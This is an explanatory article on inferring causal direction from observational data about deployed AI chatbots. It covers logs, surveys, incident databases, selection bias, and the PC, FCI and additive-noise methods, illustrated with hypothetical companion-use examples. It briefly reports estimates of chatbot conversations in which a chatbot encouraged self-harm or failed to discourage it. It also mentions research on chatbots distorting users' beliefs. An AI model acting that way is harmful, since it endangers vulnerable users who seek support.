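# Inferring Causal Direction from Observational Data about Deployed AI

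## What causal direction means in data about deployed AI

Two things, A and B, can occur together because A causes B, B causes A, or something else causes both. The problem of causal direction is working out which of these holds. A researcher can test this with an experiment, by setting A or B and observing the other. Observational data record what people chose to do, without a researcher setting anything. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes causal inference as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and adds that it requires more assumptions than describing associations does. *Causal Models*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the formal methods to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s.

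Much of the evidence about AI systems in public use is observational. Suppose people who spend hours a day with a chatbot for company are more distressed than its other users. The chatbot may have caused their distress, they may have turned to it because they were already distressed, or a third factor, such as loneliness, may have caused both the heavy use and the distress. Redesigning the chatbot will help these people in the first case but may not in the other two.

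### What the data contain and what they lack

A deployment log is a record of what users asked a released AI system, what it answered and what happened next. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, use "log" for any record that an AI system's use generates: prompts, responses, calls to outside software, and metadata such as timestamps. Logs usually contain the least information about what happened next. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1.5 million conversations from one week on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Although several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, they examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow a person from one chat to the next and learned of a consequence only if the user mentioned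 it in the same conversation. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so to study a whole year the team instead used conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumb up or down.

Outsiders mostly work with public collections. WildChat contains conversations that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a public demonstration site that let visitors try many models in 2023, and ShareChat contains conversations that users had made public through a link. *RAW* (2026), a study of how to measure aversion to refusals in such data, lists the fields in two of these releases. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no timestamps or user identifiers, so an analyst cannot tell whether two conversations came from the same person or which came first, which severely limits any inference about causal direction. WildChat has timestamps and a scrambled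 form of each user's network address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used those addresses to link conversations over time but treated its user-level results with caution, since a match shows only that two conversations *may* involve the same user. It also excluded data from September 2024 onward to avoid most of a surge in automated prompts.

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that none of these collections is a random sample of AI use. Political conversations in ShareChat were 16.9 percentage points more likely to include a user taking a stance than those in WildChat, even after adjustment for model group, language, length, topic and purpose. The age of the data also matters. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested WildChat as a public stand-in for OpenAI's private traffic. WildChat gave coarse information about which failures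 were common, but recent private data gave more accurate predictions.

Surveys record how people say they feel, which logs do not. Their results depend on people's memory and honesty, and on who responds. The questions can also change between waves. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a two-wave survey of users of the character chatbot service Character.AI, asked for a single main purpose in its first wave and for a rating of every purpose in its second, because people turned out to have several.

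Incident reports start from the harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, mostly from news stories. An event enters a database only if someone notices it, blames an AI system, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up and accepts the report. Slow harms tend to fail one of these steps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependency rarely produces a single reportable event, and none of its cases includes the child's own account. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes a bias toward large English-speaking companies. Developers may hold fuller internal reports, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that outsiders cannot analyse them.

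A raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much the system is used, and how often use goes wrong. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US chatbot conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the failure rate fell from 60% to about a third. These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot. A bigger problem for inferring causal direction is that incident reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they offer no comparison with people who used the same system and came to no harm.

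### One table, three causal graphs

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 1,000 users, all of whom answer a survey. Of these, 200 (20%) are heavy companion users, of whom 60 (30%) are distressed. Among the other 800, 120 (15%) are distressed. In total, 180 users (18%) are distressed.

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, without cycles. (If distress and use feed each other, the graph needs dated variables, such as use in March and distress in April.) The arrows stand for mechanisms. In the notation of Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, each variable satisfies an equation

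$$X_j = f_j(\mathrm{Pa}_j, N_j)$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}_j$ are its direct causes and $N_j$ is noise, independent of the noise in every other equation. At least three graphs fit the survey:

- **Use causes distress.** A fifth of users become heavy users for reasons unrelated to distress. Heavy use then raises the chance of distress from 15% to 30%.
- **Distress causes use.** Life outside the chatbot leaves 180 people distressed. A third of them (60) become heavy users, against 17% of everyone else (140 of 820). This is reverse causation, the case in which the supposed effect is the cause.
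- **Loneliness causes both.** There are 400 lonely users. Half of them are heavy users, and nobody else is. Distress affects 30% of the lonely, whether they use the chatbot heavily or not, and 10% of the rest. The 200 heavy users are then all lonely, and 60 of them are distressed. The other 800 consist of 200 lonely people, 60 of them distressed, and 600 who are not lonely, 60 of them distressed, which again gives 120. Loneliness here is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables associated even if neither affects the other.

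Each of the three graphs reproduces every number in the survey exactly, and each would fit a survey of ten million users with the same percentages just as well.

The graphs imply different results when someone intervenes. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value. In the equations, it replaces the mechanism for X with a fixed value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Suppose the company ends heavy use by capping everyone's hours, and the cap has no other effect. If use causes distress, the rate among former heavy users drops to the 15% seen in everyone else, and the overall rate falls from 18% to 15%. If distress causes use, the same 180 people are still distressed, and the rate stays at 18%. If loneliness causes both, the cap leaves people just as lonely, and the rate also stays at 18%.

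| Graph | Distressed users, if heavy use ended | Heavy users, if distress ended |
|---|---|---|
| Use causes distress | 15% | 20% |
| Distress causes use | 18% | 17% |
| Loneliness causes both | 18% | 20% |

The last column covers the opposite hypothetical intervention, such as a therapy that works for everyone. That intervention would distinguish the two graphs that we cannot tell apart by capping hours.

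P(distress | not heavy) is 15% under every graph, because it only describes the people who are not heavy users. P(distress | do(not heavy)) is 15% or 18%, depending on the graph. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they sort causal questions into three layers: seeing (what goes with what), doing (what an intervention would change) and imagining (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). For almost all sets of mechanisms, in a precise mathematical sense, data from a lower layer are not enough to answer the questions of a higher one, so some knowledge of the mechanisms has to come from another source.

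Real cases may also involve more than one of these causal arrows. Lonely people might seek out a chatbot that relieves some of their distress. Ending heavy use would then raise the rate above 18%, and the survey alone can't rule this out. If the cap doesn't affect the 800 others, 120 of them remain distressed, but anywhere from zero to all 200 of the former heavy users could be distressed. Without further assumptions, the overall rate after the cap could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 32%.

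### Associations that come from who is in the data

So far every user has answered the survey. Selection bias is a distortion that arises because inclusion in the data depends on the variables under study or on their causes. It can produce an association between unrelated variables.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, half are lonely, half are keen on programming, and the two traits are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 250 people. Half of the people with at least one trait try a chatbot, but only a tenth of those with neither do. The chatbot's log therefore covers 125 people who are lonely and program, 125 who are only lonely, 125 who only program, and 25 who are neither lonely nor programmers. In the log, 50% of the programmers are lonely, compared with 125 of the 150 others, or 83%. An analyst who sees only the log might conclude that programming protects people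 from loneliness, although 50% of both groups are lonely in the full population.

Epidemiologists call a variable with two causes, like trying the chatbot here, a collider. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that holding a collider fixed can bias an analysis, whereas with a confounder the bias can come from ignoring it. A dataset that contains only users holds the collider fixed. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that a skewed sample can distort associations as well as percentages, although researchers often assume the associations will be roughly right. In one much-discussed finding, smokers seemed to catch COVID-19 less often. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* showed that selection into the sample can create large associations of this kind even if smoking has no effect.

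The companion-use numbers could arise in the same way. Suppose that 15% of heavy users and 15% of other users are actually distressed, but that distressed heavy users are about 2.4 times as likely as everyone else to answer the survey. The responses would then show distress in 30% of heavy users and 15% of other users, even though neither use nor distress causes the other and no confounder affects both.

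### Finding the arrows and measuring the effect

Causal discovery means learning some or all of the arrows of a causal graph from data. Effect estimation means assuming a graph and estimating the size of an effect. An analyst who believes that use causes distress will subtract the 15% distress rate among lighter users from the 30% rate among heavy users and report an effect of 15 percentage points. Another analyst, who believes that loneliness causes both use and distress and has measured loneliness, will compare heavy and lighter users among the lonely, find a 30% distress rate in each group, and report no effect. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but they assumed different graphs, so more data would make their estimates more precise without resolving their disagreement.

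In his blog review *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman distinguishes qualitative claims about the direction of arrows from quantitative claims about "how much". He agrees with Pearl and Mackenzie on this distinction but doubts that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct.

Discovery is the harder task when use and distress are the only variables. Neither "use causes distress" nor "distress causes use" implies any independence between them, so the two graphs belong to the same Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that independence patterns cannot distinguish. A discovery method needs more information, such as a third variable, the shape of the noise, or a change of setting that changes one mechanism but not another. It also needs assumptions to interpret that information, such as faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel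 each other out. Kugler and colleagues argue that such assumptions are often untestable and that researchers have no shared standard for choosing among them.

### Two practical questions

An association between a model and an outcome may come partly from model influence, which is the effect of the model's behaviour, and partly from user selection, which is the effect of different people choosing different models, features or amounts of use. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. The model's average rating goes up partly because of who picked it. In programming, a difficult codebase can affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether its fix works.

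Sharma and colleagues faced this question with a year of rated conversations. Signs of possible distortion became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Despite the timing, the release alone does not seem to explain the increase, because it should have caused a sudden jump and the rates rose gradually over several months. A shift toward riskier topics does not fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different kinds of users may have started leaving ratings. The researchers do not attribute the increase to any single cause, which seems right given what they could observe.

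**Did a model cause a given harm?** A court or a bereaved family asks about one person, and they can't get the answer from a causal graph of the whole population, even a correct one. Even if use causes distress, some of the 60 distressed heavy users would have been distressed anyway, and the survey data don't identify which ones. The relevant quantity is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that a harm that followed an exposure would not have occurred without it. This belongs to the layer of imagining because it compares what happened to a person with what would have happened to them without the chatbot, and a log can contain only what happened.

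## Inferring direction from conditional independence

Two variables are independent if the value of one carries no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if they are independent within every group of people who share a value of the third. In the survey of 1,000 chatbot users, heavy use and distress were dependent. If this was only because loneliness caused both, they would be independent given loneliness. Among equally lonely users, heavy users would be no more likely to be distressed than light users. Causal graphs differ in the independences they imply, so an analyst can test for independences in the data and discard the graphs that don't fit.

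### From a graph to its independences

The rule for reading independences off a graph is d-separation. As Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, explain, it works path by path. A path is any chain of links between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and a variable on the path is a collider if the arrows on both sides point into it. Whether a path is open depends on what the analyst holds fixed:

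- Holding a non-collider fixed blocks the path.
- A collider blocks the path on its own, unless the analyst holds the collider or one of its effects fixed.

Two variables are d-separated if no path between them is open. Loneliness causes both heavy use and distress, and the path it creates between them is open until the analyst compares lonely people only with each other. Loneliness and programming both lead people to try the chatbot, but the path through trying it is blocked unless the analyst looks only at people who tried it. The chatbot's log includes only those people, which is why programmers looked less lonely in it.

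Under the Markov condition, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. This makes d-separated variables independent in the data. Kugler and colleagues note that the condition holds whenever equations with independent noise describe the data. Faithfulness, the converse, requires every independence in the data to come from d-separation. It can fail because effects that happen to cancel can also make variables independent. Many methods also assume causal sufficiency, meaning that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones.

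In the chain A→B→C, its reversal A←B←C and the fork A←B→C, A and C are dependent but become independent given B, so the three graphs belong to the same Markov equivalence class. In the collider A→B←C, A and C are independent but become dependent given B, so it is the only member of its class.

With only two variables, there is no other variable to hold fixed, so a dependence between X and Y fits X→Y, Y→X and a hidden common cause equally well. A third variable can help, but only if the three show the right pattern of dependence and independence.

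### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, searches for such patterns. Suppose an analyst has data on loneliness, free time, heavy chatbot use and lost sleep. In truth, loneliness and free time are unrelated, each leads to heavy use, and heavy use leads to lost sleep. The analyst doesn't know this and proceeds as follows:

1. Link every pair of variables, which gives six links.
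2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent. The link between loneliness and free time goes.
3. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent given one neighbour, then given two, and so on. Lost sleep is independent of loneliness given heavy use, and of free time given heavy use, so two more links go. The three that remain all end at heavy use.
4. Find each triple A–B–C in which A and C have no link. If A and C became independent without holding B fixed, B is a collider, so draw A→B←C. Loneliness and free time were independent from the start, so both get arrows into heavy use.
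5. Direct any remaining link if one of its two directions would create a collider that step 4 ruled out. An arrow from lost sleep to heavy use would make heavy use a collider between loneliness and lost sleep. The arrow must therefore run from heavy use to lost sleep.

The analyst has learned that heavy use makes people sleep less, without running an experiment or using dates. The inference depends on heavy use having two unrelated causes, which make it a collider. In a graph with no such collider, PC leaves every link undirected. Glymour and colleagues report that PC converges on the correct equivalence class as the sample grows, if the Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency hold and the observations are independent draws from one population.

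### Hidden causes and the FCI algorithm

Causal sufficiency is implausible for a deployment log, which does not record whether a user is lonely, ill or newly divorced. The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) drops this assumption. It removes links much as PC does, but then marks each end of each remaining link with an arrowhead, a tail or a circle. A circle means the tests do not determine whether that end is an arrowhead or a tail.

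| FCI output | Reading, if there is no selection bias |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, perhaps through other variables; they may also share a hidden cause |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other; they share a hidden cause |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A; A causes B, they share a hidden cause, or both |
| A o–o B | The direction is unresolved |

FCI can sometimes detect a hidden cause. Glymour and colleagues give an example in which Y and Z share a hidden cause, while X affects only Y and W affects only Z. X is independent of Z, which makes Y a collider, and W is independent of Y, which makes Z a collider. FCI therefore puts an arrowhead at both ends of the link between Y and Z. FCI can also rule out a hidden cause. If heavy use and lost sleep shared one in the PC example, heavy use would be a collider on the path from loneliness through that hidden cause to lost sleep. Loneliness and lost sleep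 would then be dependent given heavy use, but in the example they are independent given heavy use.

Under selection bias, a tail at A shows only that A causes B or affects who is in the data. FCI's marks remain correct, but Versteeg, Zhang and Mooij knew of no systematic procedure for extracting causal relations from them when they wrote *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022).

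### A randomly assigned model version

Now suppose a company gives 1,000 randomly chosen users a new model version and keeps another 1,000 on the old one. Call the version V, heavy use X and distress Y. The new version raises the share of heavy users from 20% to 40%, and in every group the extra heavy users are a random draw from those who would not otherwise be heavy users. Users of the old version match those in the earlier survey exactly. The table gives the distress rates that four graphs predict for each version.

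| Graph | All users | Heavy users | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use causes distress | 18% → 21% | 30% → 30% | 15% → 15% |
| Distress causes use | 18% → 18% | 30% → 24% | 15% → 14% |
| Loneliness causes both | 18% → 18% | 30% → 24% | 15% → 14% |
| Loneliness causes both, and use adds to distress | 18% → 20% | 30% → 28% | 15% → 14.7% |

If use causes distress, the graph is the chain V→X→Y. V and Y are dependent (18% against 21%), but independent given X, because the version makes no difference within either group of users. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) proves that, when X cannot cause V and there is no selection bias, a faithful graph with this pattern must have an arrow from X to Y, no arrow back, and no hidden cause of both. V and Y cannot have a link, since they are independent given X. X cannot be a collider, or holding it fixed would make V and Y dependent.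 The link between V and X has an arrowhead at X, because X does not cause V, so the link between X and Y cannot also have an arrowhead at X and must be X→Y. Therefore P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X), and the 15-point gap between heavy and other users is the effect of heavy use.

If distress causes use, V and Y are independent, because distress came first and the company assigned versions at random. They are dependent given X, because X is a collider. Among heavy users, a smaller share of those on the new version are distressed, because the version itself drew more of them in. If loneliness is a hidden cause of both distress and use, the pattern is the same, and in this example so are the percentages. The test can therefore rule out an effect of use on distress, but it cannot distinguish reverse causation from a hidden cause. PC would report that distress causes use, because it assumes there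 are no hidden causes. FCI would leave a circle at the distress end of the edge.

The last row is probably the most realistic. In it, V and Y are dependent whether or not we condition on X, so all three pairs keep their links and neither algorithm can orient the link between use and distress.

An analyst can still make progress in that case by also assuming that V affects Y *only through* X. Any difference in distress between the versions must then come from use. Distress rose by 2 percentage points and heavy use by 20, so heavy use raises the risk of distress by 2/20, or 10 percentage points, which is the true effect in that row. The same division gives 15 points in the first row and zero in the middle two. Geneticists use this reasoning with inherited gene variants in place of V. Hemani, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Orienting the causal relationship between imprecisely measured traits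 using GWAS summary data*, warn that the "only through" assumption is difficult to test.

A new model usually violates the assumption that the version (V) affects distress (Y) only through hours of use. The model may be warmer, more flattering or quicker to recommend a doctor, and any of these could affect people whose hours don't change at all. V then affects Y directly, and all three pairs of variables can be associated even if hours of use have no effect. Dividing the version's effect on distress by its effect on hours would wrongly attribute the effects of what the model said to hours of use. Randomly varying a message limit would come closer to satisfying the assumption, although hitting a limit may itself upset people. The company can still compare distress between the versions, which measures the overall effect of switching models.

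### Weak effects, noisy measures and wrong tests

The percentages so far assume an unlimited sample. Because the effect is weak, a conventional 5% significance test with 1,000 users per version would detect the difference between 18% and 21% only about 40% of the time. In the other 60% of trials, PC would treat V and Y as independent, make X a collider, and conclude without qualification that distress causes use, although in the true graph use causes distress. Detecting the difference 90% of the time would take about 3,700 users per version.

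*How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure in a three-variable chain where each variable has an effect of 0.2 on the next, so the first affects the last by only 0.04. It reports that PC misses the dependence between the first and last variables in most simulations, even with 10,000 samples. That looks too pessimistic, because the standard formula implies a miss rate of about 3% at 10,000 samples and 76% at 1,000. When PC does miss the dependence, it normally removes the link between the two ends before testing whether they are independent given the middle variable, so its output doesn't reveal the mistake. Variants that run this extra test can catch it.

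Such cases are near-violations of faithfulness. The effects don't cancel exactly, but the dependence is too weak to detect. To rule them out, statisticians assume *strong* faithfulness. This requires that whenever the graph leaves two variables connected given the variables held fixed, their partial correlation (the correlation that remains after linear adjustment for those variables) is stronger than some threshold λ. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) shows that this can be restrictive even with three variables. For linear models with Gaussian noise, exact violations of faithfulness have probability zero if the effect sizes come from a continuous distribution. Violations of strong faithfulness have positive probability, and they become more common as graphs gain variables and links. Without some such assumption, PC will recover any particular faithful graph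 given enough data, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them. Someone with ten million chat logs therefore can't tell from faithfulness alone whether they have enough.

Exact cancellation is also more plausible than it sounds. In another example from Faltenbacher and colleagues, one variable raises an outcome directly and lowers it by the same amount through a second variable. The PC algorithm outputs a collider, and none of the tests it has run contradict the graph. A new chatbot version could have similarly opposing effects if it increased use, which raised distress, and gave better advice, which lowered distress. A developer that adjusted each release until complaints stopped rising would push the two effects toward cancelling.

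Noise in the measurement of use causes a different error. If someone shares an account or leaves a window open, recorded hours differ from real ones, and holding recorded hours fixed does not hold real hours fixed. Hemani and colleagues show that the covariance between V and Y that survives the adjustment is

$$(1 - D)\,\mathrm{cov}(V, Y)$$

where D is the share of the variance in recorded use that reflects real use. If a fifth of the variance is noise, a fifth of the covariance remains, and the chain no longer passes the test. Hemani and colleagues simulated a method that tests both directions and keeps the better-supported one. With enough noise in the cause, it tended to choose the wrong direction, and larger samples made the wrong answer look *more* certain. A precisely measured effect can be a better guide to the true cause than a poor measurement of the cause itself. Gastonguay, Keele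 and Churchill (2023), in *The trouble with triples*, found a related problem, in which measurement error makes a variable look like a partial intermediary when it has no causal effect on the outcome.

In a larger graph, one mistake can spread, because PC uses each collider to orient other links. Faltenbacher and colleagues consider a row of linked variables in which the tests find two colliders some distance apart. PC must point the links between them to the right if it starts from the left collider and to the left if it starts from the right one, and no graph satisfies both. Some software marks the conflict, but other software keeps whichever arrow it drew last, so the result depends on the order of the columns in the data. If the left collider was the mistake, the arrows on its far side may also be wrong, although no conflict appears there. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*,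 a tutorial, describes a variant called PC-stable that finishes all tests that condition on a given number of variables before removing any link. This reduces the dependence on column order, but a wrong test result can still lead to wrong arrows.

Faltenbacher and colleagues propose that researchers report a coherency score, the share of the tests PC ran whose results match its final graph. Computing it requires no further tests or knowledge of the true graph. They tried it on a dataset of 392 cars that software documentation uses to illustrate PC. The default run showed no conflicts, but the score was 0.917, so at least one test was wrong or no graph of the assumed kind fits the data. Fuel economy and engine displacement were independent given several pairs of features, only one of which included horsepower, and the choice of pair changed the arrows. Across 10,400 simulated graphs, lower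 scores went with larger errors on average.

They also suggest computing the score on growing portions of the data. A score that rises with sample size points to chance errors, while one that stays low suggests a violated assumption. But a perfect score doesn't prove the graph correct, as the weak chain and the cancelling effects both show. If hidden causes connect every pair of variables, PC finds no independences and returns a graph with every link, which matches the tests perfectly. This may well be true of usage data, so a high score there would be only weak evidence that the graph is correct.

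### Experiments on existing users

Random assignment keeps the comparison between versions fair, but it does not remove selection bias that arose earlier. An A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns versions of a product, normally enrols people who already use the product. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Selection Meets Intervention*, show that standard causal discovery methods can give wrong results in this setting, even when they include a variable for selection, because they treat selection as happening after the intervention.

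Their example is a drug trial. Blood glucose and hearing are unrelated in the population, and each has a score spread evenly between 1 and 2. Both contribute to a disease, and the trial enrols only people whose scores add up to at least 3. Half of them receive a drug that lowers glucose by 0.5. Since glucose doesn't affect hearing, hearing scores have the same distribution in both groups. But the groups differ among patients whose glucose is now 1.25. Untreated patients must have hearing scores of at least 1.75 to be in the trial. Treated patients had glucose of 1.75 when they enrolled, so their hearing scores can be as low as 1.25. Treatment and hearing are therefore independent overall but dependent given glucose, which leads a standard method to the false conclusion that hearing affects glucose.

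The same could happen with a chatbot. Suppose heavy use and distress are unrelated in the population, but each makes people more likely to remain users and so to enter the A/B test. A version that changes use will then produce the pattern in the middle rows of the table, although distress does not cause use and nothing causes both. That pattern could therefore come from reverse causation, a hidden cause, selection, or a combination of these. Luo and colleagues prove that intervening on one variable cannot distinguish reverse causation from selection in this example, but that adding an intervention on the other can. Here, the second intervention might be to offer an effective treatment for distress to some users chosen at random. Their use will change if distress causes use, but not if only selection links the two.

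Selection can also hide a true effect of use on distress. Luo and colleagues' analysis implies that if distress influenced who enrolled, V and Y can remain dependent given X even when V affects Y only through X. The chain pattern then disappears, and the analyst can no longer orient the links. More broadly, Versteeg and colleagues prove, with a computer search over all graphs of the relevant kind, that under selection bias no pattern of independences among three variables can establish that one causes another, even if the analyst knows that neither of the others causes V. Some four-variable patterns can establish causation, including the one in the PC example, where two unrelated causes lead to heavy use and heavy use leads to lost sleep. If selection had acted on heavy use or its effects, loneliness and free time would no longer look unrelated. An analyst using this approach on A/B tests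 therefore needs at least a second independent influence on use.

### Faithfulness as a convention

All these methods rely on faithfulness, and Kugler and colleagues argue that researchers prefer it by convention. They compare it with *covariance-faithfulness*, which requires partial correlations to be zero exactly where the graph implies d-separation. Either assumption is enough to find the equivalence class if causal sufficiency holds. Neither implies the other, and both are equally untestable. One of their counterexamples has three equations:

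$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad X_2 = X_1 + N_2, \qquad X_3 = 2X_1 - X_2 + N_3$$

The noise terms are independent, with mean zero, variance one and a non-Gaussian shape. Substitution gives X₂ = N₁ + N₂ and X₃ = N₁ − N₂ + N₃. The covariance of X₂ and X₃ is the variance of N₁ minus the variance of N₂, which is zero, but the two variables are still dependent. If the noise is uniform, for instance, an extreme value of N₁ + N₂ requires both terms to be extreme in the same direction, which forces N₁ − N₂ close to zero. The example satisfies faithfulness, since no independence holds among the three variables, but it violates covariance-faithfulness. A method that uses only correlations would remove the link between X₂ and X₃ and make X₁ a collider, reversing both of the arrows that leave X₁. Kugler and colleagues construct a case of the opposite failure, in which covariance-faithfulness holds and faithfulness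 doesn't.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellations have probability zero. Researchers first made that argument for linear models with Gaussian noise, where faithfulness and covariance-faithfulness coincide, so it supports both equally. This seems a good objection to treating faithfulness as the default, though it doesn't make either assumption more plausible for chatbot users. The distinction also matters in practice because Fisher's Z, a common test for PC, checks whether a partial correlation is zero. Outside the linear Gaussian case, an analyst who uses it is relying on covariance-faithfulness, perhaps without knowing it. Zero correlation is equivalent to independence for two yes-or-no variables, such as version and distress, so comparing distress between versions avoids the problem.

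Kugler and colleagues also ask why order in time gets so little attention as an assumption, when many studies measure variables at known dates. The basic PC algorithm ignores timestamps. If a log shows that someone's heavy use began in March and a survey shows that their distress began in April, the analyst can rule out an arrow from the April distress to the March use before running any test. Loneliness in February may still have caused both.

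## Inferring direction from the shape of the noise

The methods so far need a third variable, because a dependence between two variables is compatible with either direction. That is only true if the mechanism between them can take any form. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, explain that whenever a function of X and independent noise generates Y, some other function of Y and independent noise would generate the same data in reverse. Restricting the form of the function can break this symmetry. The additive noise model does so by requiring the effect to equal a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause:

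$$Y = f(X) + N$$

In one possible model, hours of chatbot use raise or lower average distress, but the scatter around that average is the same for light and heavy users. An analyst can check whether the data fit this model, then swap the two variables and check again. If the model fits in only one direction, that is evidence that causation runs in that direction.

### Straight lines

Both directions fit if the relationship is a straight line and everything is Gaussian (bell-shaped). Suppose Y = X + N, where X and N are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one. The line that best predicts X from Y is Y/2, which leaves a residual (the part of X that the line doesn't explain) of

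$$X - \tfrac{1}{2}Y = \tfrac{1}{2}(X - N)$$

This residual is uncorrelated with Y, as it always is after fitting a line by least squares. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero correlation implies independence. "Distress causes use" is therefore also a valid additive noise model, and we cannot identify the true direction from the noise, however much data we collect.

If X and N are instead uniform between −1 and 1, the residual is still (X − N)/2 and still uncorrelated with Y. But as in the earlier example with uniform noise, an extreme value of X + N forces X − N close to zero. The residual therefore depends on Y, so the reverse model fails, while in the true direction N is independent of X by construction. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) shows that, in general, a straight-line model with a nonzero slope has a straight-line reverse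 if and only if X and N are both Gaussian.

Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, turned this asymmetry into LiNGAM, a method for any number of variables. It assumes linear effects, no cycles, no unmeasured common causes, and independent noise terms that are continuous and non-Gaussian. It does not assume faithfulness, so effects that cancel each other are not a problem in principle. LiNGAM uses independent component analysis to search for weighted sums of the variables that are independent of each other. If Y = bX + N, those sums are X and Y − bX. Only the first consists of a single variable, so X is the cause. With more variables, the algorithm looks for an order in which each sum contains one new variable and otherwise only earlier ones.

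### Curves

Even Gaussian variables can reveal a direction if the relationship is curved. Suppose distress climbs steeply over the first few hours of use and then levels off, with the same scatter in distress at every level of use. A distress score on the steep part of the curve is compatible with a fairly narrow range of hours, while a score on the flat part is compatible with a wide range. The scatter in use therefore changes with distress, so the reverse model, in which distress drives use, fails.

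Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, proved that an additive noise model usually fits in only one direction. Their theorem assumes smooth distributions that give every value some probability. For a given curve and noise distribution, apart from some degenerate choices, the distributions of X that permit a reverse model all lie in a three-dimensional space, while the space of possible distributions has infinitely many dimensions. Peters, Mooij and colleagues list five families that contain all the exceptions, under similar conditions. One is the linear Gaussian case. The other four need special non-Gaussian distributions and either a straight line or a curve that keeps rising or falling but flattens out at one end, so a U-shaped curve is never an exception.

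Hoyer and colleagues give an exception in which Y = −X + N and both X and N follow the skewed Gumbel distribution. X then also equals log(1 + e^(−Y)) plus noise independent of Y, so a model in the wrong direction fits exactly. LiNGAM would still find the right direction because it allows only linear relationships. Whether a direction is identifiable therefore depends partly on which functions the analyst allows in the wrong direction.

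### A worked example

The idea also works for whole numbers. Let X be a level of chatbot use, equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The distress score is Y = X + N, where N is a coin flip worth 0 or 1. Each of the eight combinations of X and N has probability 1/8.

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 | Y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
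| X = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| X = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Every row has the same shape. Whatever the level of use, distress is equally likely to match it or exceed it by one, so the noise is independent of X. In the columns, a distress score of 0 or 4 determines the level of use, while a score of 1, 2 or 3 leaves two possibilities. Subtracting a different number g(Y) in each column shifts the remaining values of X but can't turn one value into two, so no reverse model has noise independent of Y. The inferred direction is therefore from use to distress.

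This conclusion depends on preferring additive mechanisms. The same table would result if distress came first, taking the values 0 to 4 with probabilities 1/8, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, and then determined use. Distress of 0 would always lead to use of 0, and distress of 4 to use of 3. For the values in between, use would equal distress or one less, with equal probability. That mechanism isn't additive, but nothing in the data rules it out. Mooij and colleagues state that the preference is an empirical assumption, not a theorem. They justify it as a kind of Occam's razor, since a non-additive mechanism would need a special combination of probabilities to produce the same data as an additive one in the opposite direction.

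*Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2009) gives the conditions under which both directions fit when at least one variable has finitely many values. The values of X must split into groups that are shifted copies of each other, with probabilities in the same proportions. The function must be constant within each group, and the noise must never let two groups produce the same value of the other variable. The example fails the last condition because use of 0 and use of 1 can both lead to distress of 1.

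### The residual test

With real data, the procedure is as follows:

1. Check that X and Y are dependent.
2. Regress Y on X, allowing curves, and test whether the residuals are independent of X.
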